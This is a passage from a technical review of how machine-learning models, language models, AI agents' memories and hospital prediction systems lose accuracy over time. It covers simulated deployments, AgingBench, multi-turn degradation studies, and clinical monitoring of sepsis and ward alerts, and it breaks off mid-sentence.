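Vardal and colleagues warn that frequent false warnings could lead people to ignore the monitor or turn it off. They suggest waiting for several high-risk images before giving a warning. If each image had an independent 5% chance of triggering a false warning, a run of three would begin at about one image in 8,000. But consecutive images from a moving car look alike, so their errors tend to occur together and the improvement would be smaller. Waiting also delays the warning when the danger is real.

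## Controlled experiments: ageing of models and AI agents

Ageing is a decline in a system's performance as time passes since it was trained or put into service. Monitoring can only record the decline that happens to occur, whereas in an experiment researchers choose the system's age at testing and can hold constant much of what would change in ordinary use. Some experiments measure age in days, others in sessions with a user or turns of a single conversation, so their results are not on the same scale.

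### Simulated deployments of ordinary models

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, trained models on old records and tested them on later ones. They used four common types: penalised linear regression, random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks. Each model learned from one year of data that ended on a random date t₀, and the researchers then measured its error on data from dT days later. They ran 20,000 such simulated deployments, with random start dates and ages, and compared the two errors:

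E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. Suppose a model that predicts flight delays has an MSE of 100 when new, or a typical error of about 10 minutes. If its MSE is 200 a year later, E_rel is 2 and the typical error is about 41% larger, at about 14 minutes.

The same ratio can also represent very different losses in performance. Vela and colleagues kept only combinations of model and dataset with an initial R² between 0.7 and 0.9, where R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the model accounts for. If that variation stays the same, doubling the MSE lowers an R² of 0.9 to 0.8, but lowers an R² of 0.7 to 0.4. A safety requirement would normally limit the error itself, and E_rel alone does not show whether a model has crossed such a limit.

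Performance degraded in 91% of the 128 combinations. In some, the error grew gradually, at most linearly. In others, it stayed low for a long time and then rose explosively. A third pattern was growing variability, in which the median error changed little while the gap between good and bad deployments widened. A team that knew only the median could not tell that its own deployment was one of the bad ones.

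Two models could also age differently on the same data. On weather records from Basel, a neural network predicted accurately for a year before its error rose sharply, while linear regression stayed accurate for several years. A neural network's errors also varied more with the seasons when it was trained on three months of weather records instead of a full year.

### Questions about the 91%

The 32 datasets came from 15 airports, 11 stocks, four outpatient clinics and two weather measurements in one city. The 26 airport and stock datasets were probably correlated within each group, since a storm can delay flights at several airports and a crash lowers most share prices. This leaves far fewer than 128 independent tests. Every model predicted a quantity, such as a delay or a price, so the experiment did not cover models that classify patients, recognise pedestrians or write text.

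Vela and colleagues also do not state how much a model had to degrade to count towards the 91%. Later in the paper they call a model accurate while E_rel is below 2, but they do not say whether the 91% uses this limit. If any clear upward trend in error counted, the result shows that ageing is common in such models but gives little information about how often it is serious.

They also argue that ageing is separate from drift, because they trained models at random dates and some models coped well with drifting data. This goes too far, because a frozen model would have the same expected error at any age if the joint distribution P(x, y) stayed exactly the same. A systematic rise in error therefore requires some drift, even if it is only seasonal. Random start dates do not remove that drift, because the gap between training and testing still grows with dT.

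The experiment does support a narrower claim, that the amount of drift in the data does not reliably predict how much a particular model's performance will degrade. For example, if a share price climbs steadily, the drift is the same for a linear model and a random forest. The linear model can extend the trend, but the random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it cannot predict a price above the highest one in that data.

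Vela and colleagues recommend running this test before release and choosing the model partly by how well it ages. A developer with a safety requirement could replace the limit of 2 with the requirement's error limit, then find the age at which, say, 5% of simulated deployments had exceeded it. That age would be a reasoned expiry date for the acceptance test, as long as conditions keep changing about as fast as they did in the past.

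### Language models and newer text

For language tasks, testing one model on text from successive years makes it hard to separate ageing from changes in the difficulty of the test. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, avoided this problem by fixing the test period and varying the training period. They used GPT-2, an early language model, on eight tasks, including guessing a US politician's party from a tweet.

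A model tuned on tweets from 2015 had an F1 score of 91.4 out of 100 on tweets from that year and 48.4 on tweets from 2020, a fall of 43 points. A model tuned on tweets from 2020 scored 78.0 on the same 2020 test, so 29.6 points of the fall, or about six a year, came from the age of the first model's training data. The other 13.4 points came from the 2020 test being harder.

Their temporal-degradation score combines many such comparisons. If S(t′→t) is the score of a model trained on period t′ and tested on period t, then

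D(t′→t) = −(S(t′→t) − S(t→t)) × sign(t′ − t)

Losses count as negative when the training data is older than the test data and positive when it is newer, so they lie along a rising line. The slope of that line, averaged over test periods, estimates how many points a model loses for each period separating the training and test data. The slope was 7.72 for guessing a politician's party, 5.46 for identifying a news article's publisher and only 0.26 for predicting the star rating of a restaurant review. Further training on unlabelled tweets from 2020 did not make up for the 2015 model's lack of up-to-date labels, raising its score on the 2020 test only from 48.4 to 50.8.

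Studies of newer models mostly vary the date of the question instead. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, found that more powerful models of that period predicted world events better at first but declined faster after release. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 on medical guidelines from different years. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines became more recent, without a sharp drop at the date each model's training data ended. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's knowledge is sound up to that date.

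The losses can be large. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that check whether citations are genuine, the false-positive rates of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick rose by 35 to 62 percentage points on papers from 2024 and 2025. But the question format can create or hide such a decline. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight frontier models on scientific papers from a 26-month period. Accuracy fell for papers published after the models' training data ended when the questions were fill-in-the-blank, but not when a language model had written questions about the same papers.

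### AgingBench: ageing in an agent's memory

In all these tests, the world changes while the system stays the same. An AI agent with a memory changes too. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu et al.) measures this with a benchmark called AgingBench, which generates a long series of conversations between a user and an assistant, then asks the agent about things the user said. The six scenarios cover a researcher's papers, a person's budget and diet, decisions from project meetings, plans for a codebase, a personal notebook, and a mixture of travel, shopping and email.

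The experiments covered ten memory systems and six models in more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions. Four models were from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and none was its maker's most capable model. A 50-session history contains about 122,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In these histories, the user states all the lasting facts within the first eight sessions, and the agent answers questions at ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50. The later sessions add similar details. For example, the user gives a library membership number once and later mentions the numbers of an uncle and a cousin.

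Software compares each answer with the known correct one, so the scores do not depend on another model's judgement. A stronger model given the whole history answered 99% of the questions correctly, and an audit flagged 3.7% of the questions as flawed. Most of the failures below therefore come from the agents rather than from impossible questions.

AgingBench has a separate metric for each of four kinds of ageing. The examples in this table are invented and assume an agent with eight lasting facts and three values that the user changes.

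| Kind of ageing | What goes wrong | Metric | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Summaries and rewrites drop details | Share of facts missing from memory at the last checkpoint | 2 of 8 facts are missing: 0.25 |
| Interference | Similar entries crowd out the right one | Fall in accuracy from first to last checkpoint, counting only facts still in memory | 8 of 8 correct at first, then 3 of the remaining 6: 0.50 |
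| Revision | The agent uses a superseded value | Share of changed values for which it gives a version other than the current one | 2 of 3 answers are out of date: 0.67 |
| Maintenance | An event such as a model replacement damages the memory | Extra share of stored facts lost, compared with an identical run without the event | 6 of 8 kept without the event, 4 of 8 with it: 0.25 |

Separating the metrics prevents one failure from counting twice. For example, if the agent has forgotten a changed value, its answer does not also count as out of date. But every fact has equal weight, so forgetting a nut allergy would count the same as forgetting a favourite shop. The metrics measure reliability, so a developer testing for safety would need separate questions about facts that could hurt someone if the agent got them wrong.

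### Locating the fault

An agent that gives a wrong answer may have failed to store the fact, failed to find it, or had it in view and misused it. To tell these apart, Zhu and colleagues ask the same questions under three conditions:

1. **P1:** the agent works as deployed.
2. **P2:** the agent keeps the memory it wrote, but a perfect search returns every stored entry that contains the answer or a rival to it.
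3. **P3:** the agent receives the original passages from the conversations, again with the rivals, so that neither storage nor search can fail.

Suppose an agent's accuracy is 60% under P1, 85% under P2 and 97% under P3. Perfect search adds 25 points, which is the retrieval error, and perfect storage adds another 12, which is the writing error. The last 3 points are errors of use, because the agent had everything it needed. Improving the agent's search would therefore help most. The stages can interact, so Zhu and colleagues treat the result as an indication of the likely fault, not an exact breakdown of the errors.

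The distinction matters in one case where a user's budgeting app works with ZephyrBank and another person's app works with StarlingBank. When asked at session 50 which bank the user's app works with, six of seven memory systems answered StarlingBank. Three of the six answered correctly under P2, so the fault was in their search. The other three recovered only under P3. One of them, Mem0, had stored a note that "it" works with StarlingBank without recording what "it" was, which better search would not have fixed.

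When the agents received clean evidence under P3, they misused it at most 3% of the time. These errors became more common when Zhu and colleagues mixed the same evidence into the material each agent had been working from. The error rate rose from 4% at session 8 to 20% at session 50 for Mem0, but stayed at 2% for an agent that searched the raw conversations.

P2 and P3 require the right answers, which an operator usually doesn't know for a real user's history. The operator could instead plant known facts in a test copy of the agent and ask it about them at intervals. The labels would then be available immediately but would cover only the planted facts.

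### How the memory systems aged

These are the losses for six of the ten memory systems when gpt-6-luna, one of the OpenAI models, ran them. Lower is better.

| Memory system | How it works | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Keeps every exchange and searches them | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| MemoryOS | Stores exchanges, topic summaries and a user profile | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
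| SimpleMem | Extracts short notes and searches them | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Self-managed | Edits a notebook after each session | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Summarize | Rewrites one summary after each session | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Consolidating | Keeps the latest session and summarises the rest | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

Memory systems that keep everything lose no facts, but they often retrieve a competing or outdated value. Those that summarise within a word limit are better at keeping the latest values but lose more of the old facts that never changed. Zhu and colleagues conclude that no system is best at everything, and their table supports this, though SimpleMem comes fairly close. With the weaker gpt-4o-mini, SimpleMem's revision loss was 0.43 instead of 0.09, so a developer can't judge a memory system separately from the model that runs it.

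A stronger model improves results only on the steps it performs itself. When the prompt contained the whole history and no memory system was used, gpt-4o-mini answered 8% of factual questions correctly at session 50, compared with 94% for gpt-6-luna and 97% for claude-haiku-5.5. With Naive RAG, the same models scored 58%, 62% and 69%, because none of them could use passages that the search failed to return. With Consolidating, none scored above 8%.

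Even a strong model with the full history could not reliably answer some questions. When asked how many versions of a value there had been, gpt-6-luna was correct 92% of the time after six changes but only 6% of the time after 30, although it still gave the current value correctly 83% of the time after 30 changes. An agent that must know how many doses a patient has received should therefore keep an explicit count rather than work it out from old conversations.

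To measure maintenance ageing, the researchers replaced the model that managed the memory at session 30. When gpt-4o-mini replaced gpt-6-luna, a notebook lost an extra 18 percentage points of its stored facts. The opposite replacement saved 21 points. However, upgrading the model can also cause losses. A Consolidating memory lost an extra 64 points when claude-haiku-5.5 replaced the older claude-haiku-4.5. These effects varied widely between histories (the 18-point loss had a standard deviation of 25 points), so the individual figures are rough.

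Users may see no sign of such a loss. In one history, the user mentions a favourite cosmetics brand in session 4. As the Summarize system's summary grew, the line about the brand moved from 40% of the way through the text to 93%, and then the word limit cut it off. The agent mostly replied that it did not know, which would alert a user to the problem. In a notebook run by gpt-4o-mini, a single update deleted 86 notes. The agent later named a brand that the user's former roommate liked, and that answer would not alert a user.

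Most of the results also come from direct questions, such as who the user's nutritionist is. Accuracy fell when the agent instead had to draft an email to the nutritionist, and the agent asked the user for the missing detail in only a minority of its failed replies. Agents in real use mostly receive requests like the email task, so the figures in the table are probably optimistic.

### Decline within a single conversation

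An agent can become less reliable within a single conversation, even without long-term memory. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) took tasks that models could solve from one complete request and revealed the same information over several messages. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long it will take to prepare for a snowball fight, then gives the number of snowballs made per hour, and later mentions that some melt. Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 39% lower than with the complete request. Models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

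Laban and Hayashi ran each task ten times to separate ability from consistency. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's scores on a task, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. If a model's good runs score 90 and its bad runs 70, its aptitude is 90 and its unreliability is 20. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16% on average while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving good and bad runs of the same task about 50 points apart. This gap matters more than the average score because a safety requirement often has to hold on the bad runs. They traced the problem partly to models that guessed at missing details, answered too early and then kept to that answer.

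The test was lenient in that each simulated conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer. A model could therefore make several attempts, whereas a real user would not know which one to believe. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team later retested models from GPT-5 onward and found that the average loss had fallen from 39% to 33%. On Python programming, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

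Other recent experiments disagree about how large the loss is, largely because they set different tasks:

- In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), users changed their requirements over eight turns. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost some behaviour that had worked earlier.
- *SEQUOR* (2026) tested whether models kept following a user's instructions for 50 turns. The best, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12%. Models tended to recover when a new instruction replaced an old one.
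- In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026), the user suggested wrong answers to medical exam questions one at a time. Accuracy fell below the single-message level for 14 of 17 models.
- *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) found an abrupt failure in Moshi, a model that talks aloud. It failed to respond in time in 12.7% of cases during the eighth minute and 70.2% during the ninth.

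Some models lose little or no performance as a conversation gets longer. In *PASK* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash's score rose from 85.6 to 89.2 over the first dozen turns, perhaps because it had more context. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested how agents use evidence from earlier in a conversation and reported retention scores of 94% for GPT-5 and 74% for Claude-4.5-Haiku. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) examined models that search documents before answering and found at least one that kept nearly all its single-turn performance. For some search methods, combining the conversation into one request removed the loss entirely.

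Comparing early turns with late ones has the same weakness as comparing test years, because later questions may be harder for anyone to answer. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which is based on real patients' questions, GPT-5 scored 75.2 on opening questions and 59.0 on the first follow-ups. *ToolTurns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on second follow-ups, but warns that the grader could not see evidence the model had gathered for earlier requests and may have marked some answers unfairly.

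### A test with difficulty held fixed

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) controlled for difficulty. In 100-turn conversations, a simulated user reported events, such as a delivery of 40 crates to a warehouse, and asked a question after each one, such as how many crates the warehouse now held. A program calculated every correct answer. Each of three models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B) had 30 conversations under two conditions. In one, the model saw the full transcript, including its own earlier answers. In the other, it saw only the newest message and a correct summary of the current state.

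With the full transcript, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. It fell even when the questions never became harder. In those conversations, accuracy over the last 80 turns was 10% to 14% with the transcript and 82% to 86% with the summary. The summary is shorter, omits the model's old mistakes and supplies the right state, so the comparison does not show which of these differences helped. In a separate experiment on shorter maths tasks, GPT-4o-mini solved 69% of the tasks when it could see its own earlier replies and 90% when only those replies were removed.

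These were not the strongest models available, and even the hardest questions were too easy to test one stronger model. In AgingBench, with the full history in view, GPT-4o-mini also fell to 8%, while gpt-6-luna and claude-haiku-5.5 stayed above 90% on simple facts. Those two models might therefore also do much better on Şenol's conversations, although gpt-6-luna's failure to count changes suggests that keeping a running tally is still difficult.

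Şenol also tested whether an operator could have noticed the collapse without labels. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity between repeated attempts at the same reply rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Agreement between their final answers fell slowly, from 0.79 to 0.64, and briefly rose while accuracy was halving. The model was making the same mistakes consistently, so label-free monitors based on disagreement between answers would have given little warning.

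Even with labels, one conversation contains too few turns to reveal a moderate decline. Şenol calculated that a test on a window of 20 turns, with a starting accuracy of 80%, a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, can detect only drops of about 24 percentage points or more. Pooling the same window across 18 conversations lowers that threshold to about 5 points. Operators should therefore monitor many conversations together. Where possible, they should also store task state outside the transcript. These experiments measured accuracy and instruction-following but did not test the safeguards that reportedly weaken in long chats.

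### What simulated time leaves out

Vela and colleagues replayed real records, so their models faced changes that had actually happened. But no airline rescheduled a flight because of their predictions, whereas hospital staff act on alerts and can change the outcomes being predicted, so decline in clinical systems has to be studied in routine use. Every outcome in the replay was also available immediately, and the researchers excluded datasets with gaps, so the replay could not reproduce label lag or a broken data feed.

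AgingBench can run 50 sessions without waiting the months they might take in practice, but a number of sessions does not correspond to a fixed length of time. A programmer might hold 50 sessions with a coding agent in a week, while someone planning meals might take a year. In that year the provider could update the model several times, and the user could change phones, jobs or habits. The main experiments include one such event, the replacement of the model that manages the memory. Zhu and colleagues leave other events, such as moving a memory to a new system, to later work. They also say that their four kinds of ageing still need to be checked against records from agents in real use.

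Simulated users are also more orderly than real ones. In the experiments by Laban and Hayashi, another language model plays the user and supplies every necessary detail by the end. Laban and Hayashi expect larger losses in real conversations, because people leave things out and drift off topic. But real users can also notice a mistake and correct it or start again, which would make the losses smaller. The simulated user never acts on a wrong answer, so the error rates from these experiments cannot be converted into rates of harm.

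## Longitudinal studies: clinical systems in routine use

Researchers who follow a system while a hospital is using it can observe what simulations leave out. But they don't control what changes, so their evidence that performance fell is usually stronger than their explanation of why.

### Four unchanged systems

Kopanitsa followed four systems for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Earlier sections described the ward alert (System A), the sepsis alert (System B) and the diagnostic tool (System C). System D, an imaging tool, uses features from CT and MR scans to estimate the risk of an adverse outcome within 30 days. Radiologists can see the estimate as they write their reports. Nobody changed any of the four systems during the study.

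In this table, the three figures for AUROC and slope refer to validation, the first six months of use and the period after that.

| System | Predictions | Label lag | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ward alert | 1,240,000 | 24–72 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B, sepsis alert | 410,000 | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C, diagnostic tool | 96,000 | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
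| D, imaging tool | 68,000 | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

Both measures fell for every system. The six-month boundary is arbitrary, so Kopanitsa repeated the comparison with other boundaries. The average slope fell by 0.08 over the first three months, 0.11 over six and 0.14 over nine, while the average AUROC fell by one, two and three points over the same periods.

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration consistently failed before ranking did. This fits Systems A and B well, but not System D. In its first six months, System D's AUROC fell by three points, the largest early fall of the four. Its calibration slope was 0.95, with a confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.02, which includes the ideal value of 1. Its intercept had moved slightly, to −0.08, but a hospital that required a slope of at least 0.90 would have found nothing wrong. When the slope later fell just below that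 limit, to 0.89, the AUROC was already down seven points. A hospital that monitors only calibration can therefore miss a decline in ranking, which recalibration would not repair.

All four systems met their acceptance criteria at validation. Kopanitsa does not report those criteria, so the study shows that performance declined but not that any system violated a stated requirement.

### What a slope of 0.71 does near an alert threshold

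A calibration slope works on log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is a risk. Suppose the ward alert's estimates are still correct for patients with a score of 10%, close to the actual rate of transfers to intensive care, which was about 9%. With a slope of 0.71, the actual risk of any other patient follows from

actual log-odds = c + 0.71 × (predicted log-odds − c)

where c is −2.20, the log-odds of 10%. The last column below also applies the alert's later intercept of −0.36, on the assumption that it lowers the log-odds of every patient by that amount.

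| Score | Actual risk, slope of 0.71 only | Actual risk, slope and intercept |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 16.5% | 12.1% |
| 50% | 34.6% | 26.9% |

If the alert threshold is 20%, staff receive alerts about patients whose actual risk is only 12%. To be alerted at an actual risk of 20%, they would have to raise the threshold to about 37%. A low threshold can instead miss patients. With the slope alone, a score of 4% corresponds to an actual risk slightly above 5%, so an alert set at 5% would miss a patient it should flag. The order of the patients stays the same, so AUROC does not change.

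### Missing inputs and delays as early warnings

Kopanitsa examined what else changed as calibration worsened. The table gives standardised regression coefficients. A more negative coefficient means a stronger association with a falling calibration slope.

| Indicator | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Delayed data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
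| Change in available inputs | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in how common the outcome was | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Change in patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

All the demographic coefficients were compatible with zero. Missing inputs and delays kept their negative association in all 12 versions of the analysis, while demographics did so in only six. When Kopanitsa left out one system at a time, telemetry accounted for a further 21% to 28% of the variation in the slope, and measures of the patient population accounted for 5% to 7%.

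These associations could mislead, because if missing inputs increase over the same months that calibration worsens, the two will be correlated whether or not one causes the other. The analysis adjusted for time, which helps, but each system contributed at most 24 monthly observations. Broad measures of the population can also miss a change in how ill the patients are.

Even without proof of cause, telemetry could be useful as an early warning, because a hospital can record it as soon as the model runs. Kopanitsa proposes this sequence:

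1. Before deployment, the hospital measures the model's ranking, calibration and performance in subgroups of patients.
2. During use, it continuously monitors missing inputs, delays and available features, and investigates when they change.
3. Within days or weeks, staff decide whether the change could affect safety. If so, they repair the data feed, recalibrate the model, adjust the threshold or suspend the system.
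4. When the labels arrive, staff check whether performance had really fallen and whether their response was right.

In the study, telemetry changed before calibration or at the same time. However, Kopanitsa does not report how many days of warning a particular alarm would have given or how often it would have been false, so nobody yet knows how well the sequence would work. The ward alert's labels arrived within three days, so a regular calibration check would have revealed its decline without telemetry. Early warnings are more useful for Systems C and D, whose labels took weeks, but missing inputs were less closely associated with calibration in those two.

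Telemetry will also miss concept drift when the inputs are complete and on time. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests an additional check against an earlier outcome. A hospital could test how well a model of 30-day survival predicts survival to day five. This shortens the wait for outcomes to five days, but would not reveal a decline in performance that affected only predictions of later deaths.

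The study covers a single organisation, and the systems are anonymous, so outsiders can't check the results against other hospitals that use the same products. Kopanitsa also excluded systems that the organisation had retrained or whose thresholds it had changed. The figures are therefore not a general rate of decline for clinical AI, because the four systems studied may have declined more than well-maintained systems do, or less than systems that failed badly enough for someone to intervene.

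### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. A team at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It flagged 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

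The Michigan team tested the model over a single period, so the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures is not evidence of ageing. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the university's Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation attributes the gap to different labels. Epic counted patients billed for sepsis as cases and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a stricter definition and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. A model that mostly recognises sepsis clinicians have already noticed can achieve a high AUROC and still be of little use to them.

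Later accounts have blurred this. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) presents the model as having declined substantially over time and says it identified only 7% of sepsis cases. The model actually flagged 33% of them. The 7% were the flagged sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, for whom the alert could have made the most difference.

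Performance also depended on the hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) calculated a pooled AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites. The sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

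Michigan's decision to pause the alerts in April 2020 did follow a change over time. Nurses had reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, according to Wong and colleagues' study of 24 hospitals. Staff can quickly notice when a system starts alerting too often, but they are less likely to notice when an alert stops firing.

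Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the sites, and the old version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. All four sites had tuned the new version, so the study didn't measure how it performs without tuning.

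The new version still has serious weaknesses. At a threshold that detected 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a threshold copied from one hospital could perform very differently at another.

The alert's scores are also unreliable in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count, and the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. If the alert detects 60% of the remaining 70%, it detects only about 42% of the total. It would then fail a requirement to detect 60% of all sepsis cases, although its reported sensitivity is 60%. Telemetry can flag these unreliable scores immediately by checking for a missing blood count.

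The model updates its score every 15 minutes, so researchers can evaluate it once per hospital stay or at every prediction, and the results depend on which they choose. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), the model's second version had an AUROC of 0.86 per stay and 0.62 per prediction, with about 24 false alerts for each true one when evaluated per prediction. Figures from two dates are comparable only if both use the same unit. Otherwise, a change of method could look like a decline in performance.

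By Epic's own count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Systems that held steady

Some deployed models have maintained their performance for years. Davis and colleagues examined LACE+, a model that Vanderbilt University Medical Center uses to estimate how many patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They calculated the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions for each month from January 2018 to March 2022. The ratio varied but showed no significant trend for two and a half years, and it may have begun to fall in the final year. This measure can miss errors that offset each other, such as overestimates for some patients and underestimates for others. Vanderbilt had calibrated the model to its own patients. It also used the estimates to assess the quality of its care rather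 than to direct treatment, so the predictions were less likely to affect outcomes.

A more recent example is a model that predicts deaths after surgery. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality prediction model* (2026) found that AUROC fell modestly when a hospital ran the model on live data, though performance remained high. The original data included outpatients as well as inpatients, so the comparison mixes the effect of time with a change in the type of patient.

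A model's AUROC can improve while its forecasts get worse. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction from emergency triage* (2026) trained a model on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 and simulated its use over the next six years without retraining it. Its AUROC rose from 0.860 to an average of 0.875, but its average daily error in forecasting beds grew from 0.04 to 7.42. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022. The early figure comes from the training data, which makes the model look better than it was, and no hospital was acting on the forecasts. Still, the AUROC would have misled a manager who needed to know how many beds to prepare.

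### Alerts that prevent the outcomes they predict

Davis and colleagues point out two opposite explanations for the possible fall in Vanderbilt's ratio. The model may have started to overestimate readmissions, or the hospital may have become better at preventing them. This ambiguity is worse when the model's own predictions prompt the hospital to prevent readmissions.

Suppose that 60 of every 1,000 patients would deteriorate without an alert. The alert flags 100 patients, including 40 of the 60. Staff treat the flagged patients, and the model's accuracy never changes.

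| | No events prevented | Half of flagged events prevented | Three-quarters prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate, as a share | 40% | 20% | 10% |

The more patients the alert helps, the worse it appears to perform, and its calibration appears to worsen too. If the model correctly predicted a 40% risk for flagged patients and a 2.2% risk for the others, preventing half of the events among flagged patients would lower the measured calibration slope from 1 to 0.71.

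The ward alert's later slope is exactly the same, but prevention probably explains only a small part of the decline Kopanitsa reported, unless the patients were also becoming sicker. Prevention on this scale would have cut the number of events by a third, whereas the rate of transfers to intensive care stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%. Prevention may still have contributed, because the alert was meant to make staff act and the study did not model feedback.

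Feedback can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Sepsis labels often depend on whether a doctor ordered antibiotics and a blood culture, so an alert that prompts these orders can lead to a sepsis label and then be counted as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the second Epic model's accuracy, although the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after hospitals introduced the model.

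A model can harm patients while its AUROC rises. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with advanced cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital starts to reserve the therapy for patients whom a model predicts will survive longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond best to it. These patients now die even earlier, which makes the model's ranking look better.

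Whether a change in AUROC indicates benefit or harm therefore depends on how the hospital treated patients before. A fall can be a sign of benefit if the hospital previously treated nobody and now gives an effective treatment to high-risk patients, whereas the rise in the radiotherapy example was a sign of harm.

The same paper proves a result that seems to conflict with Kopanitsa's advice to treat stable calibration as a safety objective. A model that is perfectly calibrated both before and after deployment either changed no treatment decisions or changed them only where treatment had no effect. The proof assumes one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. In practice, a model with a small effect on outcomes could lose so little calibration that nobody would notice. The result still suggests that hospitals should aim for stable calibration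 against what would have happened without the alert, which is harder to measure.

Retraining can turn this confusion into harm. In the example above, flagged patients deteriorate 20% of the time once staff prevent half the events. A model retrained on these records would learn a risk of 20% for them instead of 40%. If the alert threshold is 30%, the model would stop flagging these patients, staff would stop treating them early, and the 20 events that staff had been preventing would occur. Fosset and colleagues describe this kind of feedback failure for sepsis alerts.

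### Telling success from decline

The simplest remedy is to hide the alert for a random group of patients and measure accuracy on them. In the example, this would recover the true sensitivity of 67%. It would also allow 20 preventable deteriorations for every 1,000 patients in the group, which is hard to justify once staff rely on the alert. A hospital could instead pause the intervention for everyone, but *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) notes that it would then have to find other work for the team that delivers it.

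Chen and colleagues use data from completed randomised trials to test how well a model predicts outcomes without treatment. Patients in the control group can be used for this, but there may be few of them, so the method also includes treated patients, giving each a weight based on their estimated risk without treatment and the estimated effect of treating them. In tests on synthetic and real data, this picked the better of two models more reliably than using the control group alone.

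Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools in the Presence of Confounding Medical Interventions*, correct the figures without withholding any alerts. They first estimate the model's effect on the outcome, CE:

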